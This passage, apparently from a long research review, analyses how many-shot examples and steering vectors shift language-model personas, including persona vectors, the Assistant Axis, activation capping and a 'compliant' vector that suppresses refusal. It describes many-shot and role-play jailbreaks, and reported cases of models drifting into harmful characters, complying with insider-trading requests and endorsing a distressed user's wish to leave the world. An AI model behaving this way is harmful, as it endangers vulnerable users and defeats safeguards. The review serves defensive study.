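They computed each steering vector as the difference between the mean activations after the character's answer and after the opposite answer. Since the character says "Yes" as often as "No", the difference between those two words should mostly cancel out. They multiplied the vector by a strength $m$, with negative values subtracting it, and added the result at the single layer where it had the most effect (layer 12 of 32 in Llama). For each of 25 prompt lengths and 33 strengths between −10 and 10, they averaged the results over 100 random selections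 of examples.

### Deriving the formula

Bigelow and colleagues describe the model as having a belief, by which they mean a probability, about which character the text calls for. Let $c$ be the character and $c'$ any other way of answering. After a prompt $x$, the odds in favour of the character are $o(c \mid x)$, and by Bayes' rule

$$\log o(c \mid x) = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

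The first term on the right is the prior, which is how likely the character was before any examples. The second is the evidence, which is how much better the character explains the examples than the alternative does. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of the character's answer equals the probability of the character, $o/(1+o)$. Log odds of 0 therefore mean a 50% chance of the character's answer, and log odds of −4 mean about 2%.

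All the examples fit the character, so for an ideal reasoner the evidence would grow as $\gamma N$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ is the weight of the first one. Real models follow the many-shot power law, and each new example counts for less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount, $N^{-\alpha}$, which gives $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

For steering, they rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept by how far its activations extend in one direction. Let $d$ be the character's vector and $\beta$ the amount of it in an activation, counted in multiples of $d$. If the hypothesis holds, the log odds equal $a\beta$ plus a constant. Adding $m$ copies of $d$ then raises the log odds by $am$, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues treat this as a change to the prior, because it doesn't depend on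 the examples. With $b$ for the log odds before any examples or steering, the whole formula is

$$\log o(c \mid x) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

(An intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite signs, so that examples would make the character less likely. That looks like a slip.) The character becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

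*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same crossover formula, without steering, to a model that must infer a hidden graph from its prompt. A negative $b$ again represents an initial bias that the examples must overcome.

### How steering moves the crossover

Suppose that $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The log odds are then $m - 4 + \sqrt{N}$, and the formula gives these chances of the character's answer:

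| Examples | Vector subtracted ($m=-1$) | No steering | Vector added ($m=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Without steering, the crossover comes at 16 examples. Adding the vector lowers it to 9, and subtracting the vector raises it to 25. The model's behaviour can seem to change suddenly even though the log odds rise smoothly, because an increase of 1 in the log odds raises the probability by only 3 percentage points at the start but by 23 at the crossover.

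The effect of steering on the crossover depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.75$ and the other numbers unchanged, the crossover would come at 256 examples without steering, 81 with the vector added and 625 with it subtracted.

Subtracting a fixed amount of the vector therefore means the attacker needs a longer prompt, but it doesn't stop the attack. In the worked example, subtracting four times the vector would move the crossover to 64 examples, which an attacker with enough room in the prompt could supply. Bigelow and colleagues found the same pattern in the real model. With long prompts, the character's answers were close to their maximum at every steering strength in the range where steering worked normally.

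### How well it fits

For each model and character, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. To test the formula, they left out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest. The table shows the correlations between the predicted and actual results, where 1 is perfect.

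| Model | Probability of the character's answer | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 took on the characters after only a few examples, and the correlation was again 0.98. It fell to 0.87 for traits that the models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

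These are strong results for such a simple formula, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so predicting the result for a missing one meant filling a small gap. The probabilities also run from near zero to near 100%, and almost any S-shaped curve with its middle in the right place would correlate well with them. A high correlation for the crossover points doesn't mean that the predicted values are right, since predictions that were always double the true values would correlate perfectly. Leaving out steering strengths also doesn't test whether results from short prompts can predict the model's behavior with long ones, which a developer would want to know.

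The formula holds only for a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of steering followed the expected curve between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two characters. With much stronger steering in either direction, the model's answers approached an even split between "Yes" and "No", even after a long prompt full of examples. Steering that strong was probably disrupting the model's ability to answer at all, rather than changing its character.

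In some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the character non-linearly or not distinctly at all, or that the steering method may have produced a poor vector. They don't report whether examples could still teach phi-4-mini the characters. If examples could, they must have worked through something that the vectors made this way didn't capture.

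### What adding up proves

The formula has no term for an interaction between examples and steering, so steering of a given strength changes the log odds by the same amount after one example as after 20. Bigelow and colleagues see this as a sign that both interventions change the same belief through a common mechanism. But the effects of two causes can add up in the output even if they follow separate paths inside the model.

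A model could have log odds of $h_1 + h_2 - 4$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are separate numbers among its activations. Steering would add $m$ to $h_1$, and the examples would add $\sqrt{N}$ to $h_2$. This model would produce every percentage in the worked example, with the same crossovers at 16, nine and 25 examples. But the examples would never change $h_1$, so resetting it to its value without them would not affect the character they taught.

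A transformer can easily produce sums like this, because the residual stream is a sum and the log odds of "Yes" against "No" depend almost linearly on its final state. Two contributions that reach the end without affecting each other will therefore roughly add up in log odds. Additivity wasn't guaranteed here, because the examples and the steering could have interacted in the 20 layers after the one where Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama. But additivity would be unsurprising whether or not the two influences shared a route.

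Additivity does count against some mechanisms. For example, if the examples switched off the part of the model that responds to the vector, steering would lose its effect as the prompt grew. But this is hard to check with long prompts. In the worked example, adding the whole vector at 64 examples raises the probability by only about one percentage point, so a much weaker effect would look nearly the same. A stronger test would fit a formula with an interaction term, such as $\delta\, m N^{1-\alpha}$, and check whether $\delta$ differs from zero. Bigelow and colleagues don't report this test.

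On simple tasks, two causes can combine while only partly sharing a path through the model. Davidson and colleagues found that their instruction vectors and demonstration vectors, which draw on partly overlapping parts of the model, gave complementary benefits when used together.

The timing of the steering also makes the results harder to interpret. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that Bigelow and colleagues steered the whole time the model was reading the examples, and that their formula doesn't cover a vector added only once. The steering may have changed how the model read each example, as well as adding something at the end. Adding the vector only at the last token, after the model has read the examples, would separate these two effects.

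Even if the formula is exactly right, a pushed model and a model given examples can be equally likely to give the character's answer but respond differently to more examples. In the worked example, a push of 4 and a prompt with 16 examples both give a 50% chance of the character's answer. Nine more examples would raise the chance to 95% in the pushed model but only to 73% in the model that had already seen 16. Under the formula, this happens because the first examples have the largest effect, and the pushed model hasn't seen any yet. A study that recorded only the answers before the extra examples would not detect this difference.

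### The missing measurement

To find out whether the examples work through the vector, researchers would have to measure how far the examples move the activations along it. With $\bar h_N$ for the average activation at the steering layer after $N$ examples, the movement in multiples of $d$ is

$$m_N = \frac{(\bar h_N - \bar h_0)\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

If the vector has the same effect on the answer whether it comes from the examples or from steering, this movement accounts for $a\,m_N$ of the total change in log odds, which is $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

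In the worked example, 16 examples raise the log odds as much as a push of $m = 4$. If those examples move the activations by 4 along the vector, the vector accounts for the whole shift. If they move the activations by only 1, it accounts for a quarter, and something else causes the rest. The curves and crossovers are identical in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by fitting the curves.

When the vector accounts for a quarter of the shift in log odds, adding its natural movement without the examples reproduces 0.25 of the shift, and resetting it with the examples in place removes 0.25. The two shares differ when measured in probabilities. Adding the movement raises the probability of the character's answers from 2% to 5%, about 6% of the total shift, while resetting it lowers the probability from 50% to 27%, about 48% of the shift.

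The derivation predicts how far the examples should move the activations along the vector. It assumes that the log odds equal $a\beta$ plus a constant, where $\beta$ is the amount of the vector in the activation. If 16 examples raise the log odds by 4 and $a$ is 1, they must raise $\beta$ by 4. Bigelow and colleagues illustrate the theory with a diagram in which examples and steering both turn the model's internal state towards the character's vector. But they do not report a measurement of how far the examples move the activations, in either the main text or the appendices.

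A smaller movement than predicted wouldn't necessarily refute the theory, because the extracted vectors only approximate the ones it assumes. The true vector might account for the whole shift even if the extracted one accounted for a quarter of it. Developers would still have a problem, though, because they can only subtract the extracted vector.

The closest measurement comes from simple tasks. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared function vectors with the changes that demonstrations cause in the same activations. It used a Qwen model that put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model that translated English into Spanish. For each model, it measured how the last token's activations at the steered layer differed between a prompt with intact demonstrations and one with shuffled answers. The function vectors that worked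 were 77 times as long as the typical difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

Shih and colleagues then tried several interventions on the shuffled prompts and measured how far each one shifted the model towards the right answer. They compared each shift with the one produced by copying the last token's natural activations from the intact prompt at the steering layer and every later layer.

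| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural activation, copied at the steering layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

So adding a vector can steer a model strongly at a point where the change produced by the context itself has almost no effect. In Qwen, several other vectors of equal size, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the right one, whereas in Llama only the right one had much effect.

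The results for the natural activations seem to contradict Hendel and colleagues, who copied a single state and kept most of the model's accuracy. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. Shih and colleagues used the seventh and eighth layers because steering was effective there, but the last token may not have collected much from the demonstrations that early in the model. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer where copying worked best. They also left out the demonstrations, whereas the later layers in Shih and colleagues' experiment could still attend to the shuffled ones. Bigelow and colleagues likewise chose the layer where steering had the most effect, so the examples may have changed the activations there only slightly.

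Evidence from written instructions is more favourable to a compact vector. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images under two different instructions, such as naming a story's topic and naming its emotion. Adding a single vector to every activation explained the largest share of the change in activations from one instruction to the other. When they added this vector at one layer while the model processed the first instruction, its behaviour moved substantially towards what the second instruction produces.

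The vector added in this experiment is the average change in activations between the two instructions, without rescaling. It didn't fully reproduce the second instruction's effect. Transformations that also rotated the activations and mixed their dimensions brought the behaviour closer, and mixing was needed to nearly recover how the model grouped the texts or images. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested only instructions, so a list of 128 answers might work differently. If it works the same way, a single vector would reproduce much of a taught character but miss changes that depend on the question.

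### Vectors made from longer prompts

Bigelow and colleagues usually made their vectors from single questions. In a side experiment with Llama and the psychopathy questions, they placed up to 128 examples before the question whose two possible answers they compared. After they scaled all the vectors to the same length, those made with examples steered the model more weakly than the one made from a bare question, although steering strengthened slightly as the number of examples grew. They call the result counterintuitive and do not explain it.

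This result may be weaker evidence against a shared direction than it first appears. If examples work by moving the activations along a character vector, a prompt full of examples should be a good place to find that vector. But the same examples seem to have come before both answers in the comparison, so whatever they added to the activations in both cases would cancel out in the subtraction. The resulting vector would capture the difference that the final answer makes once the model has already seen the pattern, not the change that the pattern itself causes.

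On the belief account, the final answer should matter less after many examples. In the worked example, the first example raises the log odds by 1 and the 17th by only 0.12. The part of the vector that represents the character might therefore shrink. But the real vector became much longer after the first example and then grew slowly in most layers, so it must have gained something else. The activations may reflect not only the character but also that an answer that breaks the pattern is unexpected.

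Scaling could then explain the weaker steering. Suppose the vector from a bare question is $(1, 0)$, where the first coordinate affects the character and the second doesn't. With examples in the prompt, it becomes $(1, 2)$. The first coordinate is unchanged, but scaling the vector to length 1 gives about $(0.45, 0.89)$, which would steer less than half as strongly. Consistent with this, the direction of the real vector changed abruptly when Bigelow and colleagues added the first example. Steering with the unscaled vectors would test this explanation.

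The change of direction is less puzzling if the model has several routes to the same behaviour, because different prompts may produce vectors for different routes. The steering reliability study mentioned earlier fits this idea, since vectors made from different types of prompt had similar average effects but didn't align. This result also fits a single route, with different irrelevant components mixed into the vectors.

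A more informative vector would come from activations recorded before the model answers. Researchers could ask the same final question after 16 examples with the character's answers and after 16 examples with ordinary answers to the same questions. The average difference in activations would be the change that the character's examples cause. Projecting this difference onto the usual bare-question steering vector would measure how much of the change that vector captures.

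### The limits of yes and no

The formula is easy to test on short answers because the model's next-token probabilities give the log odds directly. A longer answer has no single probability like this, and its character can change from one sentence to the next. Li and colleagues' results on answers with several parts suggest that one vector at the start might not be enough to keep that character consistent.

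The questionnaire also measures agreement with statements rather than harmful conduct. A model might learn to answer it as a psychopath would and still refuse to help with a crime. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test whether the examples or the vectors changed the models' answers to dangerous requests, so the crossover points show when a model starts to answer like the character, not when it becomes unsafe. The formula fits averages better than individual results, so two prompts with 16 examples each could have quite different effects, depending on which examples an attacker selects.

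The theory also treats a character as one alternative to everything else. Bigelow and colleagues tried one task with three possible answers. Its examples taught Llama to use the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" with their meanings switched. The formula still predicted the results well (correlation 0.96), but the steering vector contrasted only two options, the normal labels and the switched ones, so the task didn't test a model choosing among several characters.

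Steering a model towards one concept can also shift related ones. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate how happy, sad or angry a story was after each sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and emotions that the model rated similarly tended to move together. Dark personality traits may overlap in the same way. If examples of a psychopath's answers also make a model more narcissistic, a study that measures only psychopathy could miss part of what the prompt taught it.

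## Persona drift in conversations

Bigelow and colleagues used lists of answered questions to teach models a character. In everyday use, a chat model more often changes character because of an instruction or the way a conversation develops. The instruction usually comes in the system prompt, which an application's developer puts before the user's first message. A model can also drift during a conversation without being asked to change character, and the drift can begin early. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of chat with itself.

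Researchers have described these shifts with two kinds of vector. A persona vector represents one trait, such as sycophancy. The Assistant Axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, regardless of which character it has adopted.

### A vector for one trait

Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the recipe. For each trait, the researchers write five system prompts that call for it and five that suppress it. They combine each prompt with 20 questions that tend to bring the trait out, which gives 100 answers of each kind. They then average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, average again over the answers, and subtract:

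$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here $T$ is the set of answers that show the trait, $N$ is the set of answers that don't, and $h(x)$ is the average activation over answer $x$ at one layer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) has since applied the same formula to 53 traits.

To use the vector as a monitor, a developer takes the activation at the last token of a prompt, before the model has written anything, and computes how far it extends along $v$. A high value for the sycophancy vector would indicate that the coming answer may flatter the user. The calculation takes so little compute that an application could run it on every message.

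Such readings do change with instructions. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a language model to write system prompts that called for a trait at five levels of intensity, with five prompts at each level. The score along the persona vector rose roughly in a straight line with the requested level, except for hallucination (making up facts), where the relationship was notably weak. But this test did not compare the scores with how the model then behaved.

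### Large shifts and small ones

A high correlation between the projection onto the vector and later behaviour could mislead, because it may come entirely from the difference between types of prompt. Suppose three prompts discourage a trait and have projections of 1, 2 and 3, and a judge gives their answers trait scores of 10, 0 and 10. Three other prompts demand the trait and have projections of 9, 10 and 11, with scores of 90, 80 and 90. The correlation is 0.97 across all six prompts but zero within each group of three.

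A monitor like this would detect that someone had told the model to be evil, but a developer could also learn that by reading the prompt. It would not help rank ordinary-looking prompts by risk. Many-shot prompts raise the same problem. If a test mixes prompts with no examples and prompts with 20, the number of examples can drive both the projection and the behaviour. A useful test would hold the number of examples fixed and check whether prompts with higher projections still lead to more of the trait.

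How well a vector separates cases also depends on the trait. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tests vectors on replies to people seeking advice. It reports the chance that a reply with a given property scores higher on the vector than a reply without it, where 0.5 is guessing. This figure was 0.98 for an impoliteness vector used to detect contemptuous replies, but only 0.57 for a sycophancy vector used to distinguish replies that pushed back against the user from those that didn't. The 0.98 may partly reflect differences between models, since the replies came from differently trained versions of a model, one of which was far more impolite than the others.

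On this evidence, persona vectors can detect large shifts in some traits. It is much less certain that they can detect small shifts, and a gradual drift produces only small shifts until late in the conversation.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to ghost and hive, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they wrote five system prompts, asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, and averaged the activations over the answers in which the model actually played the role.

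Principal component analysis of these averages gave a first direction that was almost the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay near one end, and consultants, reviewers and evaluators near the other. The models' default character, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant, was at the very edge of the second group, only 3% of the range from the end. On the next nine directions it lay well inside the range. They then defined the axis more directly, as a difference in means:

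$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

They recommend this definition because nothing guarantees that the first principal component will have the same meaning in every model.

Most of the axis seems to exist before chat training. Lu and colleagues ran the same answers through the base version of Gemma, which has no chat training, and found nearly the same main directions as in the chat version. When they pushed base models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive and professional work, and less often with a spiritual calling.

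The axis is the largest of several dimensions along which characters vary. Lu and colleagues needed four directions in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama to account for 70% of the variation between roles. Two characters can therefore be equally far from the Assistant along the axis but otherwise have little in common.

Steering a model along the axis changes how readily it gives up its identity. In one example, a prompt assigned Qwen the role of a debugger, and it was then asked its name. Without steering, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

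### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and no system prompt. In coding and writing, the models mostly stayed within the Assistant's range. The models drifted far from it when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

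Lu and colleagues then tried to predict the model's position on the axis from the text of the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Answers tended to be near the Assistant after requests for checklists, explanations and edits, and far from it after emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience.

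The word "drift" may be slightly misleading. The model seems mainly to respond to the user's latest message, and to end up far from the Assistant because the conversation does. Earlier messages still matter indirectly because they influence the latest one. The measurement also averages over the tokens of the answer, so a consoling answer and a checklist would probably have different activations even if the same character had written both.

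Models' personas are less stable in long coding sessions than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations, and some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. Replacing the session's history with a summary didn't reliably undo this. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens just before the next request largely restored the usual tone, which again suggests that recent text has the most influence. The exchange also affected models that had hardly drifted, so it probably acts as a general reminder rather than correcting the drift itself. The tests measured only behaviour, not activations.

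How quickly a persona drifts may depend on the model. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found internal features that distinguish detached answers from immersion in a role. When the user expressed strong emotions, the features sometimes became active without a role-play instruction, and the model's answers turned theatrical. A small Gemma model entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

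### From drift to harm

A model that has left the Assistant's range may still behave well. To measure how often it behaves harmfully, Lu and colleagues prepared 2,750 opening turns in which the model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. They then asked the same 440 harmful questions after each opening. The model's position on the axis during the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful answers in the second.

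This is a better test of a monitor than the graded system prompts were, because the reading comes before the behaviour. But correlations of that size mean position accounts for only about 15 to 27% of the variation in harm. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Activations near the Assistant end very rarely preceded harm, so a developer could treat a high value as reassuring. However, an alarm that went off at every low value would also flag many harmless characters.

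The correlation also does not show that the axis mediates the effect, because the role instruction may have lowered the projection and encouraged harm through separate mechanisms.

### Activation capping

Intervening on the axis is a stronger test. Lu and colleagues set a limit $\tau$ for the component along the axis, and whenever an activation falls below it, they raise the component to the limit:

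$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of the activation onto the axis, with $v$ scaled to length one. If the limit is 5, activations with projections of 2 and 7 change as follows:

$$\langle h,v\rangle = 2:\quad h - v\cdot\min(2-5,\,0) = h + 3v$$
$$\langle h,v\rangle = 7:\quad h - v\cdot\min(7-5,\,0) = h$$

The first activation ends up with a projection of 5, and the second keeps its 7.

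Capping helped only when Lu and colleagues applied it to several neighbouring layers at once. The best settings capped every token at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They tested these settings on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply, such as a hacker or a cyberbully, and then ask a question that suits the character. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when asked the same questions on their own. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%.

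Lu and colleagues found that a limit on this axis caused no overall loss in instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics or emotional intelligence. Some settings even improved a few scores slightly. However, they chose the layers and the limit using results on these same tests, which tends to make the outcome look better than it is. The tests also leave out fiction and role-play, the legitimate uses that the limit seems most likely to impair.

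Standard tests can also miss other kinds of damage. When Izawa and colleagues steered smaller models hard enough to make their text incoherent, scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5%, except with the hallucination vector. Capping is gentler, and Lu and colleagues' replayed conversations read normally, but a knowledge test alone would be weak evidence that a model still writes well.

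In those replays, Lu and colleagues sent the same user messages to a capped model. In one conversation, the original Qwen's reply had called a user with worried relatives "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model's reply hedged and gently encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama's reply had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model's reply identified the messages as signs of serious distress.

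### Is capping a reset or a push?

A reset restores each request's own value without the context, while capping uses one limit for every request. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of projections in their collection of role-played and default answers, which is also close to the average for the default Assistant. (Since the Assistant lies at the upper end of the axis, they presumably count from that end.) With an invented limit of 5, the two operations compare like this:

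| Projection without the context | Projection with it | A reset adds | Capping adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the two are identical. In the second, two of the three units that capping adds are a push, because the request would have had a low projection anyway. In the third, capping leaves the whole shift in place. In the last, it alters an activation that the context did not change. This case must be common, since a limit near the Assistant's average will alter many ordinary activations.

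Capping therefore approximates a reset on average, but not for each individual request. It approximates a reset much more closely than subtracting a fixed amount does, and it acts at many layers and at every token, as a thorough reset would.

If we treat capping as a reset, we can estimate how much of a jailbreak's effect it removes. Suppose a jailbreak raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 80%, which is within the range Lu and colleagues measured. A 60% cut leaves 32%, so capping removes 48 of the 78 added percentage points, or about 62%. That is a large share for a single direction, but it may be inflated because capping can also push activations beyond a reset. Comparing this result with capping along random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to this axis.

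One of the replayed conversations suggests that some of the rest comes from the jailbreak also working through something other than the model's position on the axis, though this is a single case. A user told Qwen to be a broker of insider information, and the projection dropped. It returned to the Assistant's range without any intervention after several requests for ordinary explanations. Qwen had complied consistently before, but it refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the runs. In the other half it still complied, even though its position on the axis was back to normal.

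### A compliant persona and refusal

That other route might be a different persona direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a vector for a "compliant" character from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They contrasted the activations at the last prompt token under instructions to answer everything fully with those under instructions to be evasive. They then added the vector at layer 20 while the models read 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also removed the component along this vector at a single layer or added the refusal direction. The table shows how often the models refused.

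| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Added, with refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
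| Added, with refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |

Zhong and Li emphasize the recovery to 96.8%, but that row is uninformative because removing the vector at layer 20 simply undoes its addition there. The rows for layers 22 and 24 are more useful. Refusal mostly survives if the vector is removed at layer 22, but much less so if it stays until layer 24. The vector must therefore have much of its effect late in the model, which fits Zhong and Li's view that the persona affects whether a refusal reaches the output, not whether the model prepares one.

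They also argue that the vector doesn't simply cancel the refusal direction, because the cosine similarity between the two is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. These low values don't show that, because the effect also depends on the vector's length. Adding a vector of length 15 with a cosine of −0.18 subtracts 2.7 units along the refusal direction, which could be enough to suppress refusal. Some overlap is likely because several of the "evasive" instructions used to derive the vector explicitly tell the model to refuse. The vector may represent answering as opposed to refusing more than it represents a character.

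Llama also didn't always give harmful answers when it stopped refusing. With the vector added, 42.2% of its answers were harmful, and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. Because the shift came from the added vector and not from a persona prompt, the experiment doesn't measure what share of a persona prompt's effect can be removed.

The compliant vector is nearly orthogonal to the Assistant Axis, with cosines of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. If anything, adding it moves the model slightly towards the Assistant, so it would not trigger a cap on the axis. The cap could therefore fail to stop a prompt that makes a model more compliant without making it less like an assistant. Zhong and Li used smaller models than Lu and colleagues, so this is only a possible explanation for the harmful answers that remained after capping.

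### A few heads or many features

A persona vector has to come from somewhere in the model, and in two small models much of it comes from three attention heads. Izawa and colleagues computed persona vectors at each stage of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for six traits, among them evil, sycophancy and humour. The direction changed abruptly at one attention layer (14 in Llama, 20 in Qwen) and then stayed constant to the end. Within that layer they scored each head by how much it contributed to the vector:

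$$s_i = \langle c_i,\ \textstyle\sum_j c_j \rangle$$

Here $c_i$ is the difference in means for head $i$'s output, and the sum runs over all heads in the layer. In each model, the same three heads were among the top contributors for every trait. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

Izawa and colleagues then kept the trait-inducing system prompts in place and set the outputs of high-scoring Qwen heads to zero. The trait scores fell sharply, while removing random heads did not have this effect. This comes closer than steering does to measuring the share of the prompt's effect that is removed, because a prompt caused the trait. But they removed heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn, so the full drop took more than three heads, and they set the outputs to zero instead of resetting them.

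Since the same heads serve both evil and humour, switching them off would probably flatten a model's style in general. A developer who wanted to block only the evil character would still need the direction for that character. Steering through these heads damaged the text less than steering the whole residual stream. It gave the best balance between expressing the trait and keeping the text coherent in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The exceptions were attempts to make Llama more harmful, which suggests that harmful behaviour involves more than style.

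In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers. They think larger models may spread the function more widely. If so, three heads would be a poor guide to the models companies deploy.

Danilov and colleagues found that differences between personas were more distributed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on Gemma 3 4B while it answered as itself, played a role or wrote a story. After strict filtering, 108 features distinguished these settings at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. When playing a role (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), the model kept a core of features that it also used as the Assistant and added others. Features for tone became common in the middle layers, and features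 for content, such as animals or machinery, became common in later ones.

These findings are compatible, because three heads can write many features at once and the dictionary may split what is effectively one direction into several entries. Counting features doesn't establish how many features a developer would have to change. Still, a character that keeps the Assistant's core and adds tone in one region and content in another is unlikely to be a single vector that replaces the default one.

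### Which characters fit in a vector

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. For steering, they made a vector for each behaviour from Llama 3.1 8B and added it at layer 15. For the prompting condition, they told the model who to be. An automated judge scored from 0 to 100 how well the answers showed the intended behaviour.

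| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The steering vector worked as well as the prompt for a trait like extraversion, but much worse for the persona of Marie Curie. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a disposition but can't supply the knowledge that makes up an identity.

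The model already has that knowledge in its weights, because a prompt that gives only a name brings it out. But with the prompt, attention heads at every layer can attend to the words "Marie Curie" whenever the answer needs a fact about her. A vector at one layer gives them no such words to attend to, and averaging over many answers will have blurred most of the details. The failure is therefore good evidence against this kind of vector at this layer, but weaker evidence that no single vector could bring the knowledge out. Yang and colleagues' trained vectors, for instance, succeeded on simple tasks where extracted ones did badly.

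Steering also produced worse text than prompting did. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88 with prompts, and relevance averaged 44.0, against roughly 80. Some of the gap for public figures may reflect these broken answers, since a specific person is harder to recognise in incoherent text than a trait such as extraversion. Bas and Novak also tested only one layer of one small model, and a different layer might work better for identities.

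If the division holds, it is fairly good news for anyone trying to block harmful personas. A criminal character is dangerous mostly because of its readiness to help with crime, which is a disposition, so blocking that disposition could leave the name and life story in place. Capping had roughly this effect in Lu and colleagues' insider-trading conversation. Qwen would still play the broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

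## Broad misalignment from narrow examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues changed a model's character by telling it who to be or by choosing the subject of the conversation. Examples can also change a model's behavior, even on subjects they don't cover. When the prompt contains a few examples of reckless financial advice, some models give reckless or hostile answers to questions unrelated to money. This is a version of emergent misalignment, which researchers first found in fine-tuned models.

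### From training to prompting

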